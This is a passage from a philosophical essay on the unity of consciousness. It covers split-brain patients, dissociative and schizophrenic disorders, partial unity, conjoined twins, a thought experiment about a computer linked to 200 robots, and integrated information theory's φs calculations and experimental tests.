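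On Schechter's account, whether a split-brain patient refutes the unity thesis depends on what "subject" means. If subjects are thinkers, R and L can each have unified experience, and the thesis survives. If subjects are persons, one subject has two streams of consciousness, and the thesis is false. Bayne and Schechter could therefore agree about every experimental result and the number of streams but still disagree about the thesis. Schechter's way of counting is awkward if patients have two streams only in the laboratory, because a second thinker might then have to come into existence when the experiment begins and disappear when it ends.

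The choice of subject also changes the significance of Pinto's work. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Bayne and Schechter, say that consciousness is unified if all of a patient's experiences belong to one subject. This subject unity doesn't guarantee phenomenal unity. Suppose that DDC is a single subject who sees a square on the left and a circle on the right. If there is nothing it is like for him to see both together, he is a counterexample to the unity thesis. He wouldn't be one if he were two subjects who each saw one shape. So evidence that he is a single agent could weaken the thesis, unless it also showed that he sees the shapes together.

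De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether split-brain patients have one conscious agent or two. In *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, Schechter and Bayne (2021) distinguish a patient's unity as an agent from the unity of the patient's experience, and find it uncertain whether the patient DDC has either. They think his consciousness may be partially unified. Their agreement that the recent experiments are inconclusive is significant because they defend opposite views of split-brain patients.

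### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, have two or more identities, or *alters*, with different aims, desires and characters. In one form of the disorder, the alters take turns, and each remembers only the periods when it was active. In another, several are present at once, and the one speaking may report the thoughts of another "person" inside.

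Some philosophers argue that each alter in dissociative identity disorder is a separate subject and so must have its own stream of consciousness. But the alters may be different states of one subject. Even if they are separate subjects, alters that take turns don't have experiences at the same time, so they don't count against a thesis about simultaneous experiences. When someone changes from an adult alter to a child alter, she usually goes on seeing the same room. Her stream of experience might continue without a break while her sense of who she is changes. Her later amnesia shows that she can't remember certain experiences, not that they were separate from her other experiences when she had them.

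When alters are present together, the speaking alter may be aware of another's thoughts. Those thoughts then seem to be part of her experience, even though she doesn't regard them as hers, which weakens what looks like a better case for disunity. Similarly, a person who hallucinates a voice may attribute the words to someone else, but nobody concludes that hearing the voice is separate from the rest of the person's experience. An alter whose experiences were entirely hidden from the speaker would be a real case of division, but we couldn't detect it from the speaker's reports.

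### Schizophrenia

The psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin thought in 1896 that a breakdown in the unity of consciousness was central to schizophrenia. People with the disorder may lose track of a thought, jump between loosely connected ideas or feel that someone else has put a thought into their mind. In severe cases, they can't combine perceptions, thoughts and motives into even a simple plan, such as getting something to eat.

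The disorder is good evidence that thoughts and motives can fail to work together, but little evidence about whether the person experiences them together. Even if people need phenomenal unity to think coherently, they also need memory, attention, reasoning and control over their emotions. If one of these fails, someone could feel hungry and see food as part of a single experience and still be unable to act on it.

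The feeling that a thought belongs to someone else is also weak evidence that consciousness is divided. To find the thought alien, a person has to be aware of it, usually alongside thoughts that feel like their own. Both disorders may disrupt self-consciousness, by changing which thoughts people recognise as theirs or whether they can fit their lives into one story, while leaving phenomenal unity intact.

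## Whether experience can be partly unified or shared between minds

Split-brain patients could have one partly unified stream of consciousness only if phenomenal unity is not *transitive*. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Sharing a border is not transitive, because France borders Germany and Germany borders Poland, but France doesn't border Poland.

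Suppose that a patient sees TAX with one hemisphere, sees ABLE with the other, and feels a single fear. There is something it is like for her to see TAX while afraid, and something it is like to see ABLE while afraid, but nothing it is like to see both words together. The links then form a chain:

TAX — fear — ABLE

A group of experiences is fully unified if each is unified with every other. The two largest such groups here are TAX with the fear and ABLE with the fear. Neither group would stay fully unified if the remaining word were added, because TAX and ABLE are not unified with each other.

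The number of streams she has depends on how we define a stream. If a stream is a fully unified group of experiences that isn't part of a larger one, she has two, and the fear belongs to both. If a stream is all the experiences connected by a chain of links, she has one. If a stream must be fully unified and have no links to anything outside it, she has none. Her experiences and the links between them are the same in each case, so learning more about her wouldn't tell us which definition to choose. But if she is one subject, she is a counterexample to the unity thesis whichever we choose.

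Hurley calls consciousness *strongly* unified when each of a subject's experiences is unified with every other, and *weakly* unified when each is unified with some other. Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, points out that this definition of weak unity is too loose. A patient with two completely separate streams would satisfy it, because each experience would still be unified with others in its own stream. Lockwood therefore requires that any two experiences be linked by a chain in which each experience is unified with the next.

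### Reasons to give up transitivity

Lockwood came to the idea of partial unity by imagining that he stayed conscious while a surgeon cut his corpus callosum one fibre at a time. He assumed that he would begin with one stream of consciousness and end with two, and found it hard to believe that cutting any single fibre would turn one stream into two. If unity can fail for one pair of experiences at a time, the change can be gradual. If ten experiences depend on each hemisphere, for example, there are a hundred pairs with one experience from each side. The surgeon could break the unity of a few pairs at a time, so that each loss would be sudden but small.

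This is a good reason to take partial unity seriously, but it assumes that the change is gradual. The case of BT, a patient who performed normally with about a centimetre of his corpus callosum left, suggests that integration needn't decline in proportion to the number of fibres. Lockwood later doubted the end of his own story, because connections beneath the cortex might keep the patient partly unified even after the last fibre was gone.

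Hurley adds that transitivity would give minor damage implausibly drastic effects. Suppose someone has ten experiences, and a small cut stops two of them from being unified with each other while leaving every other link in place. If unity is transitive, those two must belong to separate streams. The other eight are still unified with both, so each stream needs its own copy of them. The person would then have eighteen experiences because of one missing link, whereas without transitivity they would still have ten.

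Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, offers a patient known as D.H. as a possible real case of partly unified experience. Surgeons cut his corpus callosum in 1975, when he was fifteen, but spared the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle of fibres that also connects the hemispheres. Tests suggested that he could combine visual information from both sides but not what he felt with his two hands. Suppose he looks at a poster with a pencil in his right hand and his left hand on his lap. Seeing the poster might be unified with the feeling in each hand, although the two feelings aren't unified with each other. Salisbury admits this simplifies the case, since the anterior commissure may carry only some visual information. The tests also measured access, so they support a gap in D.H.'s experience only as far as access is a guide to experience.

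Hurley's example comes from experiments by Justine Sergent, who flashed one numeral to each hemisphere of split-brain patients. The patients could easily indicate which number was higher, but only guessed when asked whether the two were the same or different, even though two numbers must differ if one is higher. Hurley imagines a patient who is conscious of everything involved. For this patient, seeing a 6 on the left is unified with seeing the left number as lower, which is unified with seeing the right number as higher, which is unified with seeing a 7 on the right. But seeing the 6 is not unified with seeing the 7. Marcel (1994) objects that Sergent's data may have little to do with consciousness. Hurley grants that the shared information could have been unconscious in the real patients, so her example illustrates partial unity without establishing that anyone has it.

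### Trying to imagine it

Lockwood defended partial unity but admitted that he wasn't sure it made sense. He couldn't imagine being a partly unified subject, unless it was like being his own absent-minded self, "only more so". Salisbury traces this difficulty to a picture of experience as an arena that the mind's eye surveys. On this picture, any two experiences in the arena are together, just as any two points on a plane are spatially related.

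In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne (2008) objects to partial unity because it is hard to conceive that there is something it is like to be partly unified. He agrees that a failure of imagination proves little, since we can't imagine what it is like to be a bat either, but we can at least conceive that there is something it is like to be one. He suggests that our acquaintance with our own experience reveals that if two experiences are each unified with a third, they must be unified with each other. He allows that not everyone will share this intuition and that the experimental evidence might outweigh it. He thinks that evidence by itself favours partial unity over two streams of consciousness.

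Elizabeth Schechter thinks that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, but she defends partial unity against this kind of objection in *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (Schechter, 2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her reply, the strongest version of the objection is that nothing would count as successfully imagining a partly unified consciousness, because there is no single point of view from which to imagine it. But there is no single point of view from which to imagine two separate streams either. The objection would therefore rule out both models and leave only full unity, and Schechter thinks it unacceptable to settle the question without looking at any evidence.

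We can imagine partial unity in two steps, first seeing TAX while afraid and then seeing ABLE while afraid. So a critic can't argue that two separate streams are easier to imagine because we can imagine one and then the other. In both cases, we leave out whether the fear is the same fear both times. We can learn what experiences are like by imagining them from the inside, but not how many there are, and this is a good reason not to trust the feeling that partial unity is impossible.

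Whenever we compare three of our own experiences, we have to bring all three together, so we would find them unified even if unity weren't transitive. This weakens any appeal Bayne might make to the intuition that unity must be transitive. The definition of phenomenal unity doesn't settle the matter either, because there can be something it is like to have experiences A and B together, and something it is like to have B and C together, without there being something it is like to have A and C together.

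### One fear or two

A defender of two streams can keep transitivity by saying that the patient has two exactly similar fears, one alongside each word. In a real experiment of this kind that Lockwood discusses, a split-brain patient's right hemisphere received a mildly pornographic picture. Both sides of the patient showed embarrassment, although the side that controlled speech couldn't explain why. Lockwood had suggested that one emotion, arising beneath the cortex, was unified with separate thoughts in the two hemispheres, but by 1994 he was agnostic because two similar emotions would fit the evidence equally well.

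Hurley's point that introspection can't count exact duplicates applies here too. The patient could notice that she was afraid while seeing each word, but she couldn't tell by introspection whether she had one fear or two that were exactly alike.

Bayne's rule for counting experiences excludes a second fear, and he defends the rule with an example in his 2008 paper. Suppose someone hears a tone and has two exactly similar visual experiences, only one of which is unified with the tone. They couldn't tell by introspection which one it was, or even that there were two. Yet unity is supposed to affect what experience is like, and Bayne thinks people must be able to detect that effect by introspection, at least in principle. If duplicates were possible, unity might hold in one case and fail in another that seemed just the same.

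Bayne notes that Hurley argues in the opposite direction, from the possibility of duplicates to the conclusion that unity can't consist in what experience is like. Bayne's own argument assumes that introspection could detect a failure of unity, and there are good reasons to doubt that. His rule also creates a problem for his view, because if the patient is one subject who feels afraid while seeing both words, the rule implies that she has only one fear, and her experience is then partly unified. Bayne avoids this result only because, on his switch model, she doesn't experience both words at the same time.

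Schechter uses a similar rule to argue that there are two fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her argument roughly as follows:

1. TAX and a fear belong to one perspective, and ABLE and a fear belong to another.
2. There is independent evidence that these are the perspectives of two subjects.
3. If there were only one fear, it would belong to both subjects.
4. What makes an experience the one it is depends partly on whose it is, so no experience belongs to two subjects.
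5. So there are two fears, and unity is transitive after all.

Bayne and Schechter both identify an experience partly by its subject. On this view, the patient cannot have two fears if she is one subject, or only one fear if she is two. They disagree about how many fears she has mainly because they disagree about how many subjects she is.

The weak point of Schechter's argument is the claim that no experience can belong to two subjects. Even if an experience is identified partly by who has it, two subjects might still share it, just as two people can hold a bank account jointly although the bank identifies the account partly by who holds it. The encyclopedia suggests that if subjects depend on physical processes, two subjects could have some of those processes in common, and the common part might be enough to produce an experience. Lockwood compares an experience that belongs to more than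 one whole to a Scrabble tile that is part of two words.

Salisbury argues that we needn't find a whole number of minds in such a patient. On this view, we count minds to help us imagine what a creature's life is like, so it may be useful to count the patient as one for some purposes and as two for others. This account fits the chain of TAX, fear and ABLE well. But it doesn't settle whether the patient has one fear or two, because that depends on her experiences rather than on how we count her.

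### Animals and conjoined twins

Peter Godfrey-Smith uses animals with sparsely connected hemispheres to argue that the body can help to unify a mind, and he also considers combining the two-stream view with partial unity. Scientists have observed the sparse connections, the animals' unified behaviour, and that the two sides of the brain often specialise in different tasks. The claim that these animals' experience is partly unified is conjecture. A fish might have a single feeling of alarm that is unified with what it sees on its left and with what it sees on its right, while the two sights are not unified with each other. But a fully unified fish might swim away in the same way. The octopus is another candidate because its cognitive processing seems to be substantially disunified, but this too is evidence about processing rather than experience. Bayne's doubt that human introspection could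 tell us about an octopus also applies here.

The case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan is different because there are clearly two people. The twins are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay sensory information. According to *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (Mørch, 2025), they share much but not all of their sensory information. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's.

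Several philosophers conclude that the twins share some experiences. If they do, and each twin also has private thoughts, phenomenal unity isn't transitive. A shared sight would be unified with one of Krista's thoughts and with one of Tatiana's, but those two thoughts wouldn't be unified with each other. But input from one eye that reaches both twins might instead produce two similar experiences, one in each twin. Mørch reports that even defenders of sharing accept that this fits what is known about the case. The twins' reports are unlikely to settle the question, since each could describe what she sees but couldn't say whether her sister is having the very same experience or only a similar one.

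Lockwood used imaginary conjoined twins to argue against Hurley's view that causal loops outside the brain could unify experience. If they could, he argued, twins whose heads were very close together should be able to share a consciousness by communicating from birth. He found this absurd but added that others might accept it. His objection doesn't apply to the Hogans, because he held that whatever unifies consciousness must be part of its physical basis, and the bridge between their brains is inside their heads.

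Mørch also describes an argument by Pierfrancesco Basile that no two people could share an experience. Basile holds that what an experience is like depends on everything experienced along with it, so that coffee tastes slightly different in Naples and in Edinburgh. On this view, if Krista saw a colour in a cheerful mood and Tatiana saw it in a gloomy one, their experiences would differ and so couldn't be the same experience. The argument works if the dependence is that thorough, but Mørch finds this doubtful. A mood could affect how coffee tastes without every experience affecting every other.

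### A mind in 201 places

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that the number of minds can be indeterminate (*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, 2023). Their example, adapted from a novel by Ann Leckie, is a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and keeps in constant contact with two hundred humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information.

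If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots just send it pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are two hundred. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange only brief messages, there are 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in cases where the connections are faster and richer than that, but not rich enough to make the whole system clearly one mind.

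Suppose that twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that 50% of the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or take a weighted average, which is 54%. It sends the result back, and the four dissenting robots may accept it or compromise. Decisions could work similarly. If a robot's plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the stronger plan wins, regardless of its source. If such exchanges are frequent enough, it becomes unclear whether Aleph is consulting other minds or parts of its own. When Aleph checks what a robot thinks about the flowers, it may be neither clearly introspecting nor clearly communicating.

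Their main argument resembles Lockwood's. Start with two separate minds and connect them bit by bit until they are one. Unless there is an exact point at which two become one, some of the stages in between will be indeterminate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider two ways to defend an exact point:

- **A sudden change in how the system works.** Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a system might likewise reorganise itself abruptly once it has enough connections. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen, but see no reason why it should happen in every possible system, or always at the point where the number of minds changes.
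- **A sudden change in consciousness alone.** Perhaps there must always be a definite number of points of view, even when the underlying system changes smoothly. One extra connection could then turn 201 minds into one while the system went on working and talking almost exactly as before. They object that no robot would announce that anything had changed.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because a divided mind might well report that it was unified. Their objection is stronger as a complaint that consciousness would then have hardly anything to do with how a mind works. That complaint won't persuade someone who already thinks that facts about consciousness go beyond facts about information processing.

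Indeterminacy also differs from partial unity. In the chain of TAX, fear and ABLE, it is definite which pairs are unified, and only the number of streams is unclear. In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's intermediate cases, it may be indeterminate whether two experiences are unified. Lockwood's picture can therefore describe part of the transition from two minds to one as a series of definite links, though it leaves open whether each link appears at an exact point.

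Another version of the example combines the two ideas. Most of the robots' thinking takes place in a shared box, which produces 999,999 experiences, and each robot's own circuits add one more, such as a faint shape at the edge of its vision. If the robots share the experiences from the box, unity isn't transitive. If each robot has its own copies, the box produces nearly 200 million experiences, although it would produce only 999,999 if it were connected to a single robot.

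Schwitzgebel and Nelson then imagine a switch that turns off the faint shapes. If the robots share experiences and flipping the switch merges them into one mind, a trivial change has reduced two hundred minds to one. If it doesn't merge them, two hundred minds have exactly the same experiences, and it is hard to say what makes them two hundred. They regard this as a serious problem for anyone who insists on a definite number of minds. It is less of a problem for someone who counts the largest fully unified groups of experiences. The number of these groups falls from two hundred to one, but they already shared almost all their members, so the change is smaller than the drop in number suggests.

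Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that split-brain patients, the Hogan twins, octopuses and perhaps even ordinary people may have an indeterminate number of minds too. They recognise that this is speculation. Their robot examples show at most that having an indeterminate number of minds is possible, given their assumptions about what consciousness depends on.

### Subjects that overlap

Mørch says that consciousness overlaps when two subjects share some of their experiences but not all of them. One subject might be entirely contained in the other, or each might also have experiences of its own, as the Hogan twins would.

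Many theories seem to allow overlap. If a system is conscious because of the functions it performs, a nation whose citizens together did the work of a brain's neurons would be conscious, and so would the citizens. Panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of the world have simple forms of consciousness, often implies that a person's consciousness overlaps with that of the particles in their brain. Even global workspace theory may imply overlap. If a certain network of neurons counts as a workspace, the same network minus one neuron probably does too, and so does the network minus a different neuron. Unless the theory says that only the largest of these is conscious, each brain would contain an enormous number of conscious systems. (IIT has a rule against this, its exclusion postulate.)

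Some philosophers object on moral grounds to the idea that minds can overlap. Jonathan Simon argues that people with more neurons would then contain more minds and so matter more, which he thinks is absurd. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that perhaps only experiences matter morally, so a pain shared by a thousand overlapping subjects would be one pain and count once. This reply is reasonable, but it wouldn't help if each subject had its own copy of the pain.

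Mørch argues that overlap is impossible on the most plausible account of what a subject is. The account starts from Hume's idea that a subject is just a bundle of experiences. Not every bundle is a subject, because Mary's seeing and hearing aren't a subject of their own if she also feels the warm wheel together with them. Mørch therefore defines a subject as a set of experiences that are unified with one another and with nothing else. If a subject were instead a separate thing that has experiences, nothing would prevent two subjects from having the same one. But we never find such a thing when we introspect, and Mørch sees no need to posit it.

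Overlap then leads to a contradiction. Suppose that one subject consists of experiences A, B and C, and another consists of A and B alone. A and B must be unified with C for the larger subject to exist, but must not be for the smaller one to exist. Mørch concludes that partial unity is also impossible, and that the Hogan twins can have similar experiences but cannot share the same one.

Roelofs would reject the requirement that a subject's experiences not be unified with anything else. On his view, any set of unified experiences is a subject in a minimal sense, including a person's visual experience minus one point of colour. Mørch replies that we can easily conceive of such a set having no subject of its own, but we can't conceive of a unified set having no subject if it isn't unified with anything else. This seems right about the visual example, since nothing about it suggests an additional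 point of view.

But a less extreme alternative to Mørch's definition would count a set of unified experiences as a subject if nothing outside it is unified with *all* of its members. This still excludes a subject made up of A and B alone, because C is unified with both. It also excludes Mary's seeing and hearing. Yet it allows TAX and the fear to form one subject and ABLE and the fear to form another, because ABLE is unified with the fear but not with TAX.

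The two definitions pick out different subjects only if unity can fail to be transitive, because if it is transitive, anything unified with one member of a set is unified with the rest. So Mørch can't use the stricter definition to show that unity is always transitive. The argument gives a bundle theorist good reason to deny that one subject can be contained in another, but it doesn't rule out that Krista and Tatiana Hogan share a visual experience while each has thoughts of her own.

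## From unified experience to an integrated physical system

Whether Krista and Tatiana Hogan share a visual experience may depend on how their brains connect as well as how we define a subject. Integrated information theory (IIT) offers a rule for such cases. It holds that an experience is a whole only if the physical system behind it is too, and it uses a mathematical measure to determine which systems qualify.

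In IIT, this rule comes from pairing each axiom about experience with a postulate about physical systems. Albantakis and colleagues say that a thing exists physically if it can affect other things and be affected by them. The integration axiom states that an experience doesn't reduce to separate experiences. According to the integration postulate, a conscious system must have power over its own states as a whole set of units, and this power must not reduce to that of separate subsets. A unit could be a neuron, a group of neurons or anything else that changes state.

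### How much a cut destroys

The quantity φs (system integrated information) measures how far a system is more than its separate parts. Albantakis and colleagues calculate it in these steps:

1. Choose a group of units in its present state, and treat everything outside the group as fixed.
2. Find the next state that the present state most strongly brings about, and the previous state that most strongly accounts for the present one.
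3. Divide the group into parts and cut links between them, by replacing the signals with random noise. A cut can run in one direction or both.
4. Calculate how much predictive power the cut destroys, once for the next state and once for the previous state, and keep the smaller loss.
5. Repeat this for every permitted cut. The loss at the weakest cut is φs.

For the next state, the loss is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the state's probability before the cut and q is its probability afterwards.

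Suppose that two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and that each copies the other at every step. If A is on and B is off, the probability that A will be off and B on at the next step is 1. If both links are cut, each unit receives a random signal and has an even chance of being on, so the probability of that state falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The loss is 1 × log₂(4), or 2 bits, and the calculation for the previous state gives the same result. If each unit copies itself instead, cutting the links between them leaves the probability at 1 and the loss at zero, because the pair does nothing that the two units don't do separately.

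The full theory also includes cuts to only one link. In the pair that copy each other, cutting one link lowers the probability to 1/2 and loses 1 bit, while cutting both loses 2 bits. IIT ranks cuts by comparing each loss with the most that such a cut could destroy in any system of that size, which is also 1 bit for one link and 2 bits for both. The two cuts therefore tie. IIT's tie-breaking rule selects the cut with the larger loss, so φs is 2.

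This weighting matters more in large systems. Without it, the weakest cut would often isolate a single unit, because few links join one unit to the rest. The weighting makes it possible to find a cut between two large groups joined by relatively few links, which is roughly how the corpus callosum joins the hemispheres.

The same calculation gives these results for other ways of connecting A and B:

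| Connections | Probability of the predicted next state | Probability after the weakest cut | φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Each copies the other, correctly 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.25 | about 1.37 |
| Each copies itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A copies itself and B copies A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, A affects B but B doesn't affect A, so the weakest cut, from B to A, changes nothing. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a unit that can't affect the rest of a system isn't truly part of it.

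### Whether a whole experience needs an irreducible basis

The axiom doesn't entail the postulate. Deducing the postulate would require two further premises: that the physical basis of an experience must share its essential properties, and that causal irreducibility is the physical counterpart of being a whole. The first is doubtful because what produces a thing often lacks its properties. A film looks continuous, for example, although the projector shows separate frames. As Kant argued against the view that the soul is simple, analysing the concept of a unified thought can't tell us what produces it.

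A thought experiment shows how someone could reject the other premise. Suppose an engineer cuts every connection between the two halves of Mary's brain, then sends each half the signals it would have received from the other. The signals come from a prediction that happens to be perfect, so neither half affects the other. Every neuron still fires as it would have, and Mary still says that she hears the song while feeling the warm wheel. According to IIT, the φs of her whole brain has fallen to zero, so no experience of hers spans both halves. Someone who thinks that unity depends on how neurons actually fire would say that her experience has not changed. Both sides can accept without contradiction that each experience is a whole.

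Albantakis and colleagues present the postulate as an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction. The inference relies on background assumptions, such as the existence of a world independent of experience. In their view, a good explanation covers many facts precisely, is simpler than its alternatives and makes testable predictions. This is a reasonable way to argue, but the strength of the conclusion then depends on how well rival explanations do. If a shared workspace that combined its contents into one representation could explain unity equally well, the axiom would give us no reason to prefer IIT.

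IIT does explain some striking facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet widespread damage to it doesn't affect consciousness directly. Tononi and Boly's explanation is that its small zones work largely independently and pass signals mostly in one direction, so they can't form a large integrated system. They also explain why people lose consciousness in deep sleep although the cortex stays active. A neuron that becomes active in deep sleep soon falls silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whatever input it received. Since most inputs have the same result, the present state of the cortex specifies very little about its next state.

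These explanations count in favour of IIT, but they concern whether someone is conscious at all. Integration might be necessary for any experience, while something else determines which experiences are unified.

The axiom and the postulate also differ in form, because an experience either is a whole or isn't, whereas φs comes in amounts. Unreliable copying lowers the φs of the pair from 2 to 1.37, but it makes no sense to call an experience two thirds of a whole. To turn amounts into a yes or no, IIT relies on two further principles. The first is that nothing exists more than the least it exists, which is why only the weakest cut counts. The second is that what exists is what exists the most, which IIT uses to choose between overlapping systems. Neither principle is one of IIT's axioms, and it is hard to see how introspection could support them.

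Albantakis and colleagues also claim that any system that satisfies all the postulates is conscious, because no further property is essential to every experience. This doesn't follow either, because producing an experience might require a physical condition that doesn't correspond to any property of the experience.

In a well-known 2014 objection to this claim, Scott Aaronson pointed out that IIT implies that the amount of consciousness in a simple grid of logic gates grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, even if every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, so it would be minimally conscious however large it was. That makes the result less extreme, but they accept that it may still seem counterintuitive. The grid would still have a unified experience just because of how its gates were connected.

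### Choosing between overlapping systems

The integration postulate alone would allow as many overlapping conscious systems as global workspace theory might. Mary's cortex would probably still have a positive φs without one of its neurons, and two people in conversation would presumably have a positive φs together because they affect each other. IIT rules out these extra systems with its exclusion postulate. Under this postulate, the only conscious system among those that overlap is the one with the highest φs, called a *complex*.

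In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, φs depends on how we group three units. The first unit alone has a value of 0.06, the first two together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The first two units therefore form a complex, which excludes both the smaller group and the larger one. Under IIT, we then set these units aside and search the rest for a second complex, repeating this until none are left. The pair that copy each other also form a complex, because neither unit can affect its own next state while the other stays fixed.

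The same rule determines the scale at which we should describe the system. The units of a complex could be neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller, and their states could last for milliseconds or seconds, depending on which choice gives the highest φs. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), which discusses how the theory developed, points out that under an earlier version of the rule, if neurons and whole lobes of the brain tied for the highest value, exclusion couldn't determine which of them was the basis of the experience. It also notes that the earliest versions of IIT had no exclusion postulate and allowed complexes to overlap, which shows that a theory can require integration without banning overlap.

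Barrett and colleagues plausibly say that introspection doesn't make the exclusion axiom obvious. Suppose Mary's brain also produced a smaller experience, which included the street and the song but not the warmth. Her larger experience would be exactly as it is now. So she can confirm by introspection that her experience includes the warmth, but not that her brain produces no smaller experience as well.

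The best reason to accept exclusion may be simplicity, since we don't need the extra experiences to explain either introspection or behaviour. But that is a reason to prefer one theory to another, and it doesn't make exclusion immediately given in experience.

Exclusion also makes consciousness depend on what lies outside a system. *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024) describes two complexes, AB and CD, that stop being complexes when they are integrated into a larger one, ABCD. Each may work internally as it did before, but it no longer has an experience of its own. Barrett and colleagues discuss Mørch's argument that this conflicts with another of IIT's axioms, that every experience exists for itself. They answer that the axiom makes an experience independent of any outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter can still influence whether the experience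 occurs. This answer removes the contradiction, but it is still surprising that a system could lose its consciousness without changing inside.

### When one complex becomes two

Suppose that the φs of Mary's two hemispheres together is 10, that the left has 6 alone and the right has 5, and that no other group of units has more. According to IIT, she has one complex and one experience. A surgeon then gradually weakens her corpus callosum. The value for the whole falls to 9, then 8, then 7, and she still has one experience. When it drops from 6.01 to 5.99, the left hemisphere's value exceeds that of the whole, and the left hemisphere becomes a complex. The right hemisphere has the highest value among the remaining units and becomes a second complex, so a tiny change has turned one experience into two.

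Tononi and Boly accept this consequence. They predict that if someone could gradually weaken transmission across the corpus callosum, a single consciousness would at some moment suddenly split in two. Lockwood imagined the same operation and turned to partial unity because he found such a jump hard to believe. The prediction would also be difficult to test. The signals passing between the hemispheres would be almost the same just before and just after the split, so the patient's behavior and reports would presumably be almost the same too.

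We therefore couldn't infer directly from a patient's failures in the laboratory how many experiences they had. In the example, the hemispheres exchange much less information at 6.01 than at 10, but there is one experience in both cases. Tononi and Boly think the split in real patients results mainly from cuts towards the back of the corpus callosum. This fits the case of BT, who kept about a centimetre of fibres there and showed no sign of disconnection. However, the tests on BT measured access, and nobody has calculated φs for his brain, so we can't yet use IIT to determine whether that centimetre was enough to keep his experience unified.

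IIT has implications for some rival accounts of split-brain patients. Hurley and Downey suggest that loops through the body and its surroundings could unify a patient's experience in daily life. Tononi and Boly argue that loops running out of the main complex and back, through the cerebellum for example, influence the complex without becoming part of it. Including such a loop would typically give a much lower φs, because the loop would be easy to cut. By the same reasoning, eye movements that let both hemispheres see the same kitchen wouldn't join two streams of consciousness.

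Bayne's switch model, on which a single stream moves between the hemispheres, is also hard to combine with IIT. On IIT, consciousness depends on what neurons can do as well as what they are doing, so an inactive hemisphere can still be conscious if it is ready to respond. For the switch model to work, attention would have to make one hemisphere much less responsive, not just less active. Tononi and Boly leave open whether attention can remove areas of the cortex from the main complex in this way.

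So IIT is compatible with many doubts about whether a person has only one experience. If the warmth Mary feels is separate from what she sees and hears, she has two complexes. The same is true of a split-brain patient with two streams of consciousness, and perhaps of some people with dissociative disorders. None of these cases would violate the integration postulate, because each complex would still be irreducible.

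Exclusion rules out partial unity. If a patient's single fear were unified with seeing TAX and with seeing ABLE, but the two sights weren't unified with each other, two complexes would have to share the units responsible for the fear, which exclusion forbids. Under IIT, the patient could instead have one complete experience, or two experiences with a fear in each. Alternatively, the units responsible for the fear might belong to only one complex, and the other hemisphere would react to the fear without feeling it. Exclusion also means that the Hogan twins couldn't share a visual experience while each had private thoughts.

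A defender of partial unity might look for it inside a single complex. IIT analyses the contents of an experience into distinctions, and holds that relations bind distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. Overlap isn't transitive, so the distinctions behind TAX could overlap with those behind the fear, and those behind the fear with those behind ABLE, without the distinctions behind TAX and ABLE overlapping. But IIT counts everything in one complex as one experience, whether or not a relation directly binds each pair of contents. The missing relation would suggest only that the two words didn't combine, just as birdsong and an aching leg don't.

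A convincing case of partial unity would therefore refute exclusion but not the integration postulate, which IIT's proponents could keep by letting complexes overlap again.

### What the experiments test

No experiment has measured φs in a brain. One obstacle is that just 100 units can form about 10³⁰ different groups, each with its own set of possible cuts. Barrett and colleagues identify a more basic problem. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, but on the usual ways of describing brain activity, the next state also depends on earlier states, so φs has no definite value. They conclude that researchers have measured proxies for integrated information, much as one might use a country's economic output to judge its standard of living, rather than approximations with a known margin of error.

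The most successful proxy is the *perturbational complexity index*, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. According to Tononi and Boly, the index is high both in people who are awake and during vivid dreams under the anaesthetic ketamine, which suggests that it tracks experience and not just responsiveness. Doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

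Even so, Tononi and Boly call the index a "crude proxy", and Barrett and colleagues say that measures of this kind reflect at most two of the six properties IIT starts from. In simulations, the same change to a system has often raised one proxy and lowered another. The index also can't show how many experiences a brain has. If a brain contained two complexes, a pulse might produce a varied response in either one.

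In the Cogitate project, supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers ran the experiments. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. The researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

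The test of location went fairly well for IIT, which places the main complex mostly towards the back of the cortex. Using electrodes implanted there, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 70% using prefrontal electrodes and 50% by guessing. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity. Combining the two didn't improve accuracy over using the back alone. However, the location test was not critical for IIT, because the theory concerns a system's power over itself, not how much an observer can decode from it.

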